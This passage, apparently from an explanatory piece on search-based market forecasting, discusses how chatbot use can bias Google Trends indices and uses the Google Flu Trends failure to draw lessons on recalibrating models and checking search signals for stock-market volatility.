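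People are also taking some of their questions to AI chatbots, which Google Trends does not count. The index measures a term's share of all Google searches, so it would not change if every subject lost the same proportion of searches. But if chatbots took 20% of searches about the stock market and 10% of all searches, the index for market terms would fall by about 11% with no change in the public's interest. Terms such as "dow", which people type to see a number, may lose less than questions such as "will there be a recession". A slow decline would do little harm to a model that uses weekly changes in searches, but it would bias one that uses their level.

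### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-documented failure of a search-based forecast. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate from searches alone how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. In February 2013, its estimate was more than double the figure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose reports it was meant to predict. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

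"The Parable of Google Flu" attributes the errors of Google Flu Trends to two problems. The first is "big data hubris", the assumption that a huge dataset can replace traditional data instead of adding to it. Google had compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points, far more terms than the 98 tested on the Dow. The second is "algorithm dynamics". Google kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, and people's habits changed with it, but the model relied on a given search meaning the same thing each year.

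Much of the error in Google's flu estimates was avoidable. Lazer and colleagues improved on both Google's estimates and the CDC's by combining them and recalibrating the model as new data arrived. Stock-market forecasters can do the equivalent by keeping past volatility in the model and refitting the model on a rolling window. In a reply to other researchers, Lazer and colleagues stressed that such failures are not inherent to big data.

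Market forecasters can check their predictions sooner than Google Flu Trends could, because they learn the VIX or the day's realised volatility at the close, while Google had to wait for CDC data. This helps less if search data improves forecasts only in a crisis. In a calm year, the running plot of forecast gains would then be flat whether or not the signal still works, and forecasters may not find out whether it does until the next crash.
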